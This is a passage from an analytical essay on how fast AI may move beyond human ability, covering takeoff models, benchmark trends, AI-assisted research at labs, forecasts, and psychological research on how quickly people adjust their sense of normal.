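Pay and status also depend on scarcity. People spend years memorising thousands of streets for the Knowledge, the test they must pass to drive one of London's black cabs. When satellite navigation arrived, any driver with a phone could find a reasonable route. The drivers who had passed the test knew as much as before, but their knowledge gave them less of an advantage over other drivers. Passengers gained because they had more drivers to choose from.

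Black-cab drivers still have some protection, because only licensed taxis may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Doctors and lawyers have similar protection for parts of their work, but translating a brochure requires no licence. A professional body can therefore keep a qualification valuable for a time after the skill behind it has become common. This disadvantages customers and newcomers who could do the work with AI. Without such a rule, experienced workers lose most, because they have already spent years acquiring the skill. They may regain some status if clients start to value their judgement more, but status is partly relative, so it can't rise for everyone.

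### Human-only competitions

Sports organisers have long excluded machines that would spoil a contest, such as bicycles in a marathon. Human-only chess likewise bans engines, but officials can't see whether a player has had help from one, so they search players for devices and compare their moves with an engine's. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught after using a phone in the toilet during a tournament in France.

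Statistical checks alone can't settle a cheating case. If a test wrongly flags one honest player in 10,000, an online chess site that runs it on a million honest players will flag about 100 of them. Organisers of in-person tournaments can search suspects, but a website usually can't.

The rule is even harder to enforce when people make their entries in private. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image, then revealed this and refused the prize. The following year Miles Astray won prizes in the AI category of another competition with a real photograph of a flamingo, and the organisers disqualified him. The judges couldn't tell from the pictures which category they belonged in. Organisers can ask for original camera files or drafts, but these take time to check and people may learn to fake them. A prize for unaided novels could end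 up relying mainly on the writers' honesty.

### Who gains and who loses

| | Keep the human standard | Adopt the machine's | Judge the person with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Drivers gain; people whom a computer would not have hit lose | Those victims gain; people who want to drive themselves lose | Drivers who choose sensibly when to use the computer gain |
| Patents | Firms with inventive machines gain patents on routine results; their competitors lose | Competitors gain; unaided inventors and some drug companies lose | People who find good problems gain; unaided inventors lose |
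| Diagnosis | Doctors gain; patients whose tumours only the system would find lose | Those patients gain; patients whose tumours only the doctor would find lose | Both groups gain if doctors handle disagreements well |
| Exams and hiring | People with unaided skill gain; people who are good only with AI lose | Hardly anyone passes | People with better AI gain; employers learn less about each candidate |
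| Chess | Human players gain, apart from cheats | No human can win | Players with the best engines gain |

The case for adopting the machine's standard is strongest where mistakes harm other people, such as pedestrians or patients. Adopting it makes little sense for exams and tournaments, whose purpose is to assess the people who take part.

Judging people together with their machines is an often appealing compromise that works only while the person contributes something, which human partners in chess no longer do. The same could happen in diagnosis. Suppose a doctor no longer found any tumour that the system missed, but sometimes dismissed tumours that it had correctly flagged. A hospital that still let her overrule the system on those patients would be putting her role ahead of their health.

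## How fast AI might move beyond the human range

Courts and exam boards usually take years to change a standard. That would have been fast enough to keep up with chess programs, which took about half a century to go from beginner level to the top of the human range. It would be far too slow for a takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) that lasted a few months. Nobody has seen a takeoff in general ability, so most arguments about its speed concern what would happen once AI systems did AI research. In 2026, some evidence also came from companies where AI systems already do part of that research.

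### Good's argument

In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be better at it than people are.
3. The machine will therefore design better machines, which will design better ones still.

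Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would occur and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first premise is a forecast that Good thought would probably come true in the twentieth century. The second follows from his definition. The third is the weak one, because it doesn't specify how much better each machine will be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, as Good's argument requires, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

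His definition is also stricter than necessary for the argument. AI can speed up AI research as soon as it is useful to researchers, long before it surpasses them at everything. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes an even less direct route, in which companies make money from AI and spend it on developing better AI.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides the problem into two quantities:

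rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, weighted by how good they are at it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If a company doubles its research effort but the remaining problems are four times as hard, its AI improves half as fast as before.

After the stage that Bostrom calls crossover, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If that effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, the pace depends on recalcitrance, which is how hard the AI is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles whenever intelligence does, it offsets the added effort, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If it falls, each doubling comes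 sooner than the last.

People who expect a slow takeoff can use this equation to explain why, usually by arguing that the easy improvements come first. But they can't use it to predict a date, because there is no unit for either intelligence or recalcitrance.

### The feedback model

Later researchers replaced intelligence with software efficiency, which they can measure. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half as much computing, software efficiency has doubled.

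Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on the problem) doubles. For efficiency to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its efficiency. After each doubling it works twice as fast, so

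time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*).

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. The table shows ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, assuming the first takes six months.

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
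|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

If *r* stays above 1, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time. That is impossible, so *r* must fall as software approaches whatever limits it has.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of about 1.2, so progress could either speed up or slow down. They also allow for a sudden gain when AI first takes over the research, and for *r* to fall later. They give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much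 faith in the specific numbers.

They also describe what the result might look like, using an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company might start with 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After a millionfold gain in efficiency, it might have 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. Even this scenario can be described in human units, though the last figure depends on research ability being measurable on a scale.

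The feedback loop in which AI improves AI software is the fastest because a company can copy a better program in minutes. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) describes slower loops in which AI also designs better chips and helps to manufacture more of them. If the software loop stalled, these slower loops could still accelerate progress, but chip factories take years to build.

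### Limits on computing and experiments

AI researchers need to run experiments, and the number they can run depends on how many chips they have. A thousand brilliant researchers who share one small cluster will spend much of their time waiting for it. The feedback model leaves out this limit because it assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the AI doing it.

The effect of such a bottleneck is easy to calculate. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

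overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

If AI does half of a project's work 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI on that half would only double the project's speed. To make the project go ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. When code takes less effort to produce, they can write more of it and choose experiments that need less computing. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa argues that AI has plausibly more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on how much code the company now produces. A reader countered that product teams may simply be testing more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept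 his assumptions.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider two limits on the speed of AI progress. Experiments are expensive, and training a new system from scratch takes months, so a company can't produce a new generation every week. They conclude that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. For example, a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run, accepting a smaller improvement each time. These limits give more reason to expect a slower takeoff, over months or years instead of days, than to expect none.

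### Christiano's continuous takeoff

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. In an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that there would be a slightly worse AI but doubted that it would matter much. He pointed out that an hour before physicists got the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost did, and it was of little practical use. He added that AlphaGo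 broke the trend in Go even though it contained few ideas that were new to AI.

Yudkowsky's strongest example is the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have brains very like ours, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful, and engineers usually improve whatever they aim at in small steps. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce abilities in many new fields at once. Engineers could stumble on such a change whatever they were aiming at.

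Language models since 2022 fit Christiano's picture better. They became useful in stages, and people paid for them long before any was superhuman. But world output is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years. If AI companies produced superintelligence in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, takeoff would count as fast by his definition.

Christiano now thinks something like this is possible. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano said very rapid progress was close and AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such short estimates are outliers, and that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think the extreme risks are a few years away.

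### Trends in test scores

Forecasters have used METR's time horizon more than any other measure. METR once estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but the estimate depends on which years researchers include. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's revised data, finds that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

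In April 2026 the longest time horizon was about 17 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take nearly seven more doublings, so each extra month of doubling time would delay it by nearly seven months.

| Period behind the estimate | Doubling time | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original series | 7 months | spring 2030 |
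| 2023 onward | 129 days | autumn 2028 |
| Recent growth only | 3.6 months | spring 2028 |

The two-year difference comes entirely from the choice of data. Using only recent data makes sense if something permanent has changed, but *METR Time Horizons* expects the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing they used for reinforcement learning (training by automated trial and error). A company that spends 1% of its training budget on this can easily increase the amount tenfold. Once it spends half, it can at most double the amount unless the whole budget grows.

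Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability by fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. It was usually best described by two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the data couldn't show whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up.

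The three measures that showed acceleration mostly covered mathematics and programming, so it may not extend to other work. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data for this measure from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 122 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI sets GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Globaia, a group that redraws Epoch AI's data, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November 2026. Scores therefore rose by about 12 points a year between the first two dates and 19 a year since. But the second rate depends heavily on one new record, and Epoch AI recalculates old scores whenever it adds models or tests.

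The same models do less well at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicted. This record covers only four months at one company, but Naam also has a good explanation for the gap. Test designers have to choose tasks that a computer can mark, and most office work isn't like that.

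### Research automation at Anthropic and OpenAI

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. Anthropic has divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and uses Claude to rate each month how much of that work Claude does. According to Globaia, Claude "led" 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task after a general request and a person approved the result. None of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time, while two members of staff agreed with each other only 35% of the time.

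AI takes over the easiest parts of the work first, so when it does a quarter of the work, it contributes less than a quarter of the progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress itself. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

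| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's models on many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The last two rows come from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, since some of its later progress would then have been catching up.

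METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Measured in doublings, 80% of a twofold speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such a gain is compatible with a twofold speed-up if about half of what limits progress is something AI doesn't help with, such as waiting for experiments. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

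METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during its work and wasn't confident. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster, and that he promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

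Anthropic and METR also disagree about whether a safety threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early warning level for automated research. According to Anthropic's safety document for the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the model didn't trigger the company's threshold for research automation. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this is inconsistent with METR's findings.

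Less is known about OpenAI. By March 2028, it aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field. According to The Random Archivist's newsletter *2027*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement that November. The rating is the company's own and doesn't measure how much faster its research is going.

A speed-up from AI doesn't prove that a runaway loop has begun, because a loop requires each gain to lead to another at least as large. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a new paper that models whether the feedback could sustain itself. METR's investigation of Anthropic, which both worked on, can't distinguish a one-time speed-up from a loop. The difference would be large by the end of 2027. If progress stays at twice its old pace, 2027 will bring two years' worth, while the AI Futures Project's model of a loop produces four to five.

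### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasts have changed a lot in a few months. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, moved Kokotajlo's central date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected.

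By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they pointed out that nobody knows what horizon a system would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers now, assuming that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. Under that assumption, programmers who go from 1.5 to 2 times normal speed in six months would reach 3 times six months later and 5 times six months after that.

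Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of research speeding up this much so soon at less than 4%. They were right to respond to strong evidence, but a forecast that one report can move by a year or more could easily move back.

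Mowshowitz thinks they may have moved too far. Three writers at Scheme, whose work Globaia summarises, argue that a single large training run could explain the jump. If AI's real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030. In an October 2023 AI Impacts survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave much later dates, but their answers are now three years old.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
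|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have it than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at almost every cognitive task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Less than 50% in 2027, but not far below |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |
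| Scheme | Superintelligence, if AI's speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times | Around 2030 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts concern different milestones. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if people still cut hair and repair roofs more cheaply than robots in 2040. But an AI at least as good as top experts at almost every cognitive task would presumably help build cheaper robots, so someone who expects such an AI by 2028 and cheap robots only decades later has to explain the delay.

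The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that he did so while METR was measuring the acceleration at his own company. Brief pauses in training, like those of 2026, delay a milestone by at most about the length of the pause. An agreement limiting how much computing power companies could use would have a larger effect, since it would also slow every later step.

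### When AI reaches daily life

All these dates are for what the best system can do, sometimes in a laboratory closed to outsiders. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on most people will come much later. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Factory owners took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign buildings and retrain workers around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially in places such as hospitals, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence.

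Yudkowsky accepts that institutions are slow but draws a different conclusion. He said in 2021 that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucracy. He therefore expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy. Although slow adoption is strong evidence against a sudden change in most people's jobs, it is weak evidence against a sudden change in what AI can do.

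The evidence on adoption in 2026 was mixed. Globaia, citing Stanford University's annual AI report, says that the share of companies using AI agents was still below 10% in most business functions. But spending was growing fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. A few heavy users, such as software firms, could account for much of that growth, so revenue doesn't show how many people's work has changed.

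The public also sees AI progress late and in simplified form. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by one jump, with steady progress before and after it. Researchers could see a more general acceleration only when they included the unreleased models. Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, but the model it was based on had finished training by September.

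When adoption is slow, people encounter new AI less often, but each new system is more of a shock. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months and a hospital replaces its software every two years. The engineers who build the systems will see six doublings between replacements, while the hospital's staff will go straight from a program that can do an hour's work unaided to one that can do 64 hours' worth.

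## Whether people form new reference points in time

The hospital's staff would eventually come to see the new program as ordinary. The argument's fourth premise is that people will not form substitutes for their old reference points quickly enough, so how long the staff would take matters. Long before AI, psychologists were studying how people's sense of normal changes, but they have seldom measured how long the change takes.

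### Helson's adaptation level

The American psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory from the 1930s onward. According to *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018), he wanted to explain colour vision, but economists who study welfare later took up the theory. Helson proposed that people combine everything relevant they have encountered, or even imagined, into one remembered average, the adaptation level, and judge new things as above or below it. For quantities such as weight, the average is geometric, so someone who has lifted 1-kilogram and 4-kilogram weights equally often would call 2 kilograms average (the square root of 1 × 4).

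*Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) describes a 1963 study that asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten answered 36 on average, college students 41, and people in their seventies 49. People's own ages affected their answers only moderately, since the youngest and oldest groups were about sixty years apart in age but their average answers differed by 13 years.

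Birnbaum and Rouvere's own experiments favour a rival theory. They told people what others in the same job earned, asked how satisfying various salaries would be, and compared the answers with the predictions of six theories. Only Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory accounted for all the results. In this theory, a judgement is a compromise between two numbers:

range value = (*x* − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

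rank value = how many of the others are below *x* ÷ how many others there are.

The two theories have different implications for someone who compares herself with an AI. Suppose five translators score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test, and the best of them starts to count an AI among her competitors. The calculation weights all competitors equally and the two values equally.

| AI's score | Adaptation level | Best translator's range–frequency judgement (0 to 1) |
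|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58 | 1.00 |
| 240 | 74 | 0.50 |
| 2,040 | 105 | 0.41 |

If Helson was right, the translator's 80 looks excellent to her at first, then slightly above average, then poor, and worse with every new model after that. If Parducci was right, her opinion of her ability drops sharply when the AI arrives but hardly changes afterwards, because she still outranks four of her five competitors however good the AI becomes. The salary experiments make the second outcome more likely, though judging a salary is not the same as judging your own talent. Under both theories, she can avoid the drop by leaving the AI out of the comparison.

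A population's sense of normal can also change as new generations replace old ones. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks of its youth as the standard, and so underestimated how much had already been lost. He called this "shifting baselines". Such shifts take decades, but more recent research found that the same people can change their idea of normal within a few years.

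### What counts as normal weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* that people comment on weather when it surprises them. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They then compared each week's temperature with the 1980s average for the same place and time of year. Some places and seasons had changed more than others since then, so they could test whether people still commented on unusual temperatures after several years of them.

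An unusually cold week in a cold season prompted extra posts, except in counties that had already had more than five such years in a row. Comments on hot, humid weather seemed to fade even faster, although that estimate is less precise. The pattern suggests that people base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, mostly two to four.

Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures, and they suspect that people find storms and floods harder to get used to. Their result is also hard to apply to AI. A county that has warmed by three degrees gets similar summers year after year, so its residents have time to learn what to expect, but users of AI may never spend five years with systems of the same ability.

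According to the University of Basel's *Wage increases do not have a persistent effect on job satisfaction*, a pay rise makes employees more satisfied with their jobs, but the effect almost disappears within four years as they get used to the new wage. They also become more satisfied a year before the rise, apparently because they expect it.

### An illustration of the lag

A simple model shows why a few years might be too long. Let *C* be AI's capability, measured in doublings, and *R* the level that people treat as normal. Suppose that people close the gap at a rate that depends on their adaptation time, *T*:

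rate of change in *R* = (*C* − *R*) ÷ *T*.

If AI gains *g* doublings a year, people at first fall further and further behind. As the gap widens they adjust faster, until *R* is also rising by *g* doublings a year. At that point (*C* − *R*) ÷ *T* = *g*, so

lag = *g* × *T*.

The table uses two of the doubling times that researchers have estimated for METR's time horizon, with three guesses for *T*.

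| Adaptation time | Lag if AI doubles every seven months | Lag if AI doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 doublings (3-fold) | 3 doublings (8-fold) |
| 2 years | 3.4 doublings (11-fold) | 6 doublings (64-fold) |
| 5 years | 8.6 doublings (380-fold) | 15 doublings (about 33,000-fold) |

People with an adaptation time of two years end up treating the AI of two years ago as normal, whatever the pace of progress. Faster progress makes that AI a worse guide to the current one. As long as the doubling time stays the same, people eventually stop falling further behind, though they never catch up. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, they keep falling further behind.

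This is only an illustration. Nobody has established *T* for AI, and there may be no single value. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that people adapt to good and bad events through a range of processes, including changes in attention, coping and support from other people. A nurse might stop being surprised by a diagnostic program within a week, need a year to learn what it gets wrong, and revise her idea of a good nurse only when her colleagues do.

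People may also not feel each doubling as an equal step, though the model assumes they do. Someone whose longest task takes an hour may not notice when AI goes from doing 64-hour tasks to 128-hour ones. People can also look ahead, as the employees who expected a pay rise did. A manager who knows that the length of tasks AI can do has been doubling every seven months can plan for next year's systems instead of relying on her memory of old ones, though forecasters have had to revise their estimates repeatedly.

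### Altman's case for adaptation

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks people will cope. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that, after some initial shock, most people were already used to remarkable digital intelligence. He said they had quickly gone from amazement that AI could write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it would write a beautiful novel. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that people expect.

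Altman argues that exponential progress looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. He asks readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the five years in between actually felt. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects people to find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, yet the people who do them often find them satisfying.

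The argument about the curve is good if the doubling time stays constant, because each year then brings the same multiple as the last and the lag in the model settles at a fixed value. But Altman also suggests that AI might enable researchers to do a decade's work in a year, or even a month. That would shorten the doubling time and make people's experience of 2020 to 2025 a poor guide to what followed. The example of the farmer is weaker evidence, because no farmer had to become a management consultant himself. The change took his descendants centuries, and each generation grew up with most of it already done.

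Altman also has a commercial reason to reassure people. The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* guesses that he was responding to a Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. The article is still sympathetic to his conclusion, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to make much difference to productivity.

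### Future shock and the traveller from 1750

The journalist Alvin Toffler thought there were "discoverable" limits to how much change people could absorb (quoted in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited*, 2015). He coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, and Kirkus Reviews summarised it in 1970 as the stress and disorientation people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". In *Future Shock*, he predicted that millions of psychologically normal people would collide with the future before the end of the century.

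If Toffler was right, the lag model is too optimistic, because it assumes that people adjust faster the further behind they are. People who had reached his limit would adjust more slowly or give up. But if researchers could discover such a limit, they should have measured it by now, and they haven't. Since Toffler wrote, people have taken up personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Many of them complain of stress, but stress has too many other causes to clearly support him. Toffler also wrote about people who thrive on change, so any limit presumably varies widely between people.

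The blogger Tim Urban took the idea of shock more literally. In *The AI Revolution*, Urban (2015) imagines using a time machine to bring a man from 1750 to the present, where things like cars and video calls might overwhelm him so much that he would die. Urban calls the amount of progress needed to kill someone this way a "Die Progress Unit". To do the same to somebody else, the man from 1750 would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, before people lived in cities, because someone from 1500 wouldn't be shocked enough. The first unit therefore took nearly 14,000 years and the second about 265, and Urban expects the next to be much shorter.

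The traveller struggles because he has no time to adapt to 265 years of progress. People who lived through the same progress and took two years to adapt to it would be only two years behind. Progress would have to be about 130 times as fast for them to be as far behind as the traveller.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI is likely to speed up progress tenfold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.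 His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a tenfold speed-up in technological progress would differ from ordinary history because people would not speed up with it. They compare it to a normal century of technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development, and institutions that work to fixed schedules would fall behind. A country that votes every four years would hold one election for every forty years' worth of progress.

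As a rough estimate from the lag model, a tenfold acceleration of progress would threaten institutions much more than individuals' sense of what is normal. A person who takes two years to adapt would be behind by twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace, like someone who fell asleep in 1995 and woke in 2015. She would have to learn what a smartphone was, but she would probably manage. A legal system that takes twenty years to revise a standard would be behind by two hundred years' worth, like a court in 2015 applying rules from 1815.

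MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They also expect AI advisers to help people make decisions, although people would still have to read the advice and agree on what to do. Their thought experiment is most persuasive about urgent decisions, such as how to respond to a new weapon. Many decisions can wait, and a government could sometimes delay a technology's release until it had rules for it.

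### Adjusting too easily

People can quickly come to see a change as normal and still suffer from it. Moore and colleagues tested whether people stopped commenting on extreme temperatures because the temperatures no longer bothered them, by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and continued to do so after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures.

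A frog in slowly heating water is said to stay there until it boils. This is untrue of frogs, but Moore and colleagues think something like it happens to people. They applied their estimates to climate projections for a high-emissions future and found that about a quarter of the years this century would seem cooler than people had come to expect, although the country would be warming dramatically. Frances Moore, who led the study, warned of "a risk that we'll quickly normalize conditions we don't want to normalize" (quoted in Kerlin, 2019).

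Something similar could happen with AI. People who expect each model to be astonishing may call a new one disappointing even if AI improved more that year than ever before. A designer may stop remarking that AI makes better games than she does, but still take less pride in her own games. Researchers who asked only whether AI still surprised her would conclude that she had adapted, so they would need to ask separately how she felt about her work, as Moore and colleagues did with mood.

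In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, Mowshowitz argues that being "used to" AI mostly means ignoring it. Busy people find a few easy uses for a new model, take those for granted and don't notice what else it can do. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI for a living, admitted that he hadn't found time to work out everything OpenAI's o3 could do for him. If he is right, people can feel at ease with AI while their idea of its abilities is years out of date. Altman would then be right that people got over their shock, but this would be poor evidence that they had formed new reference points.

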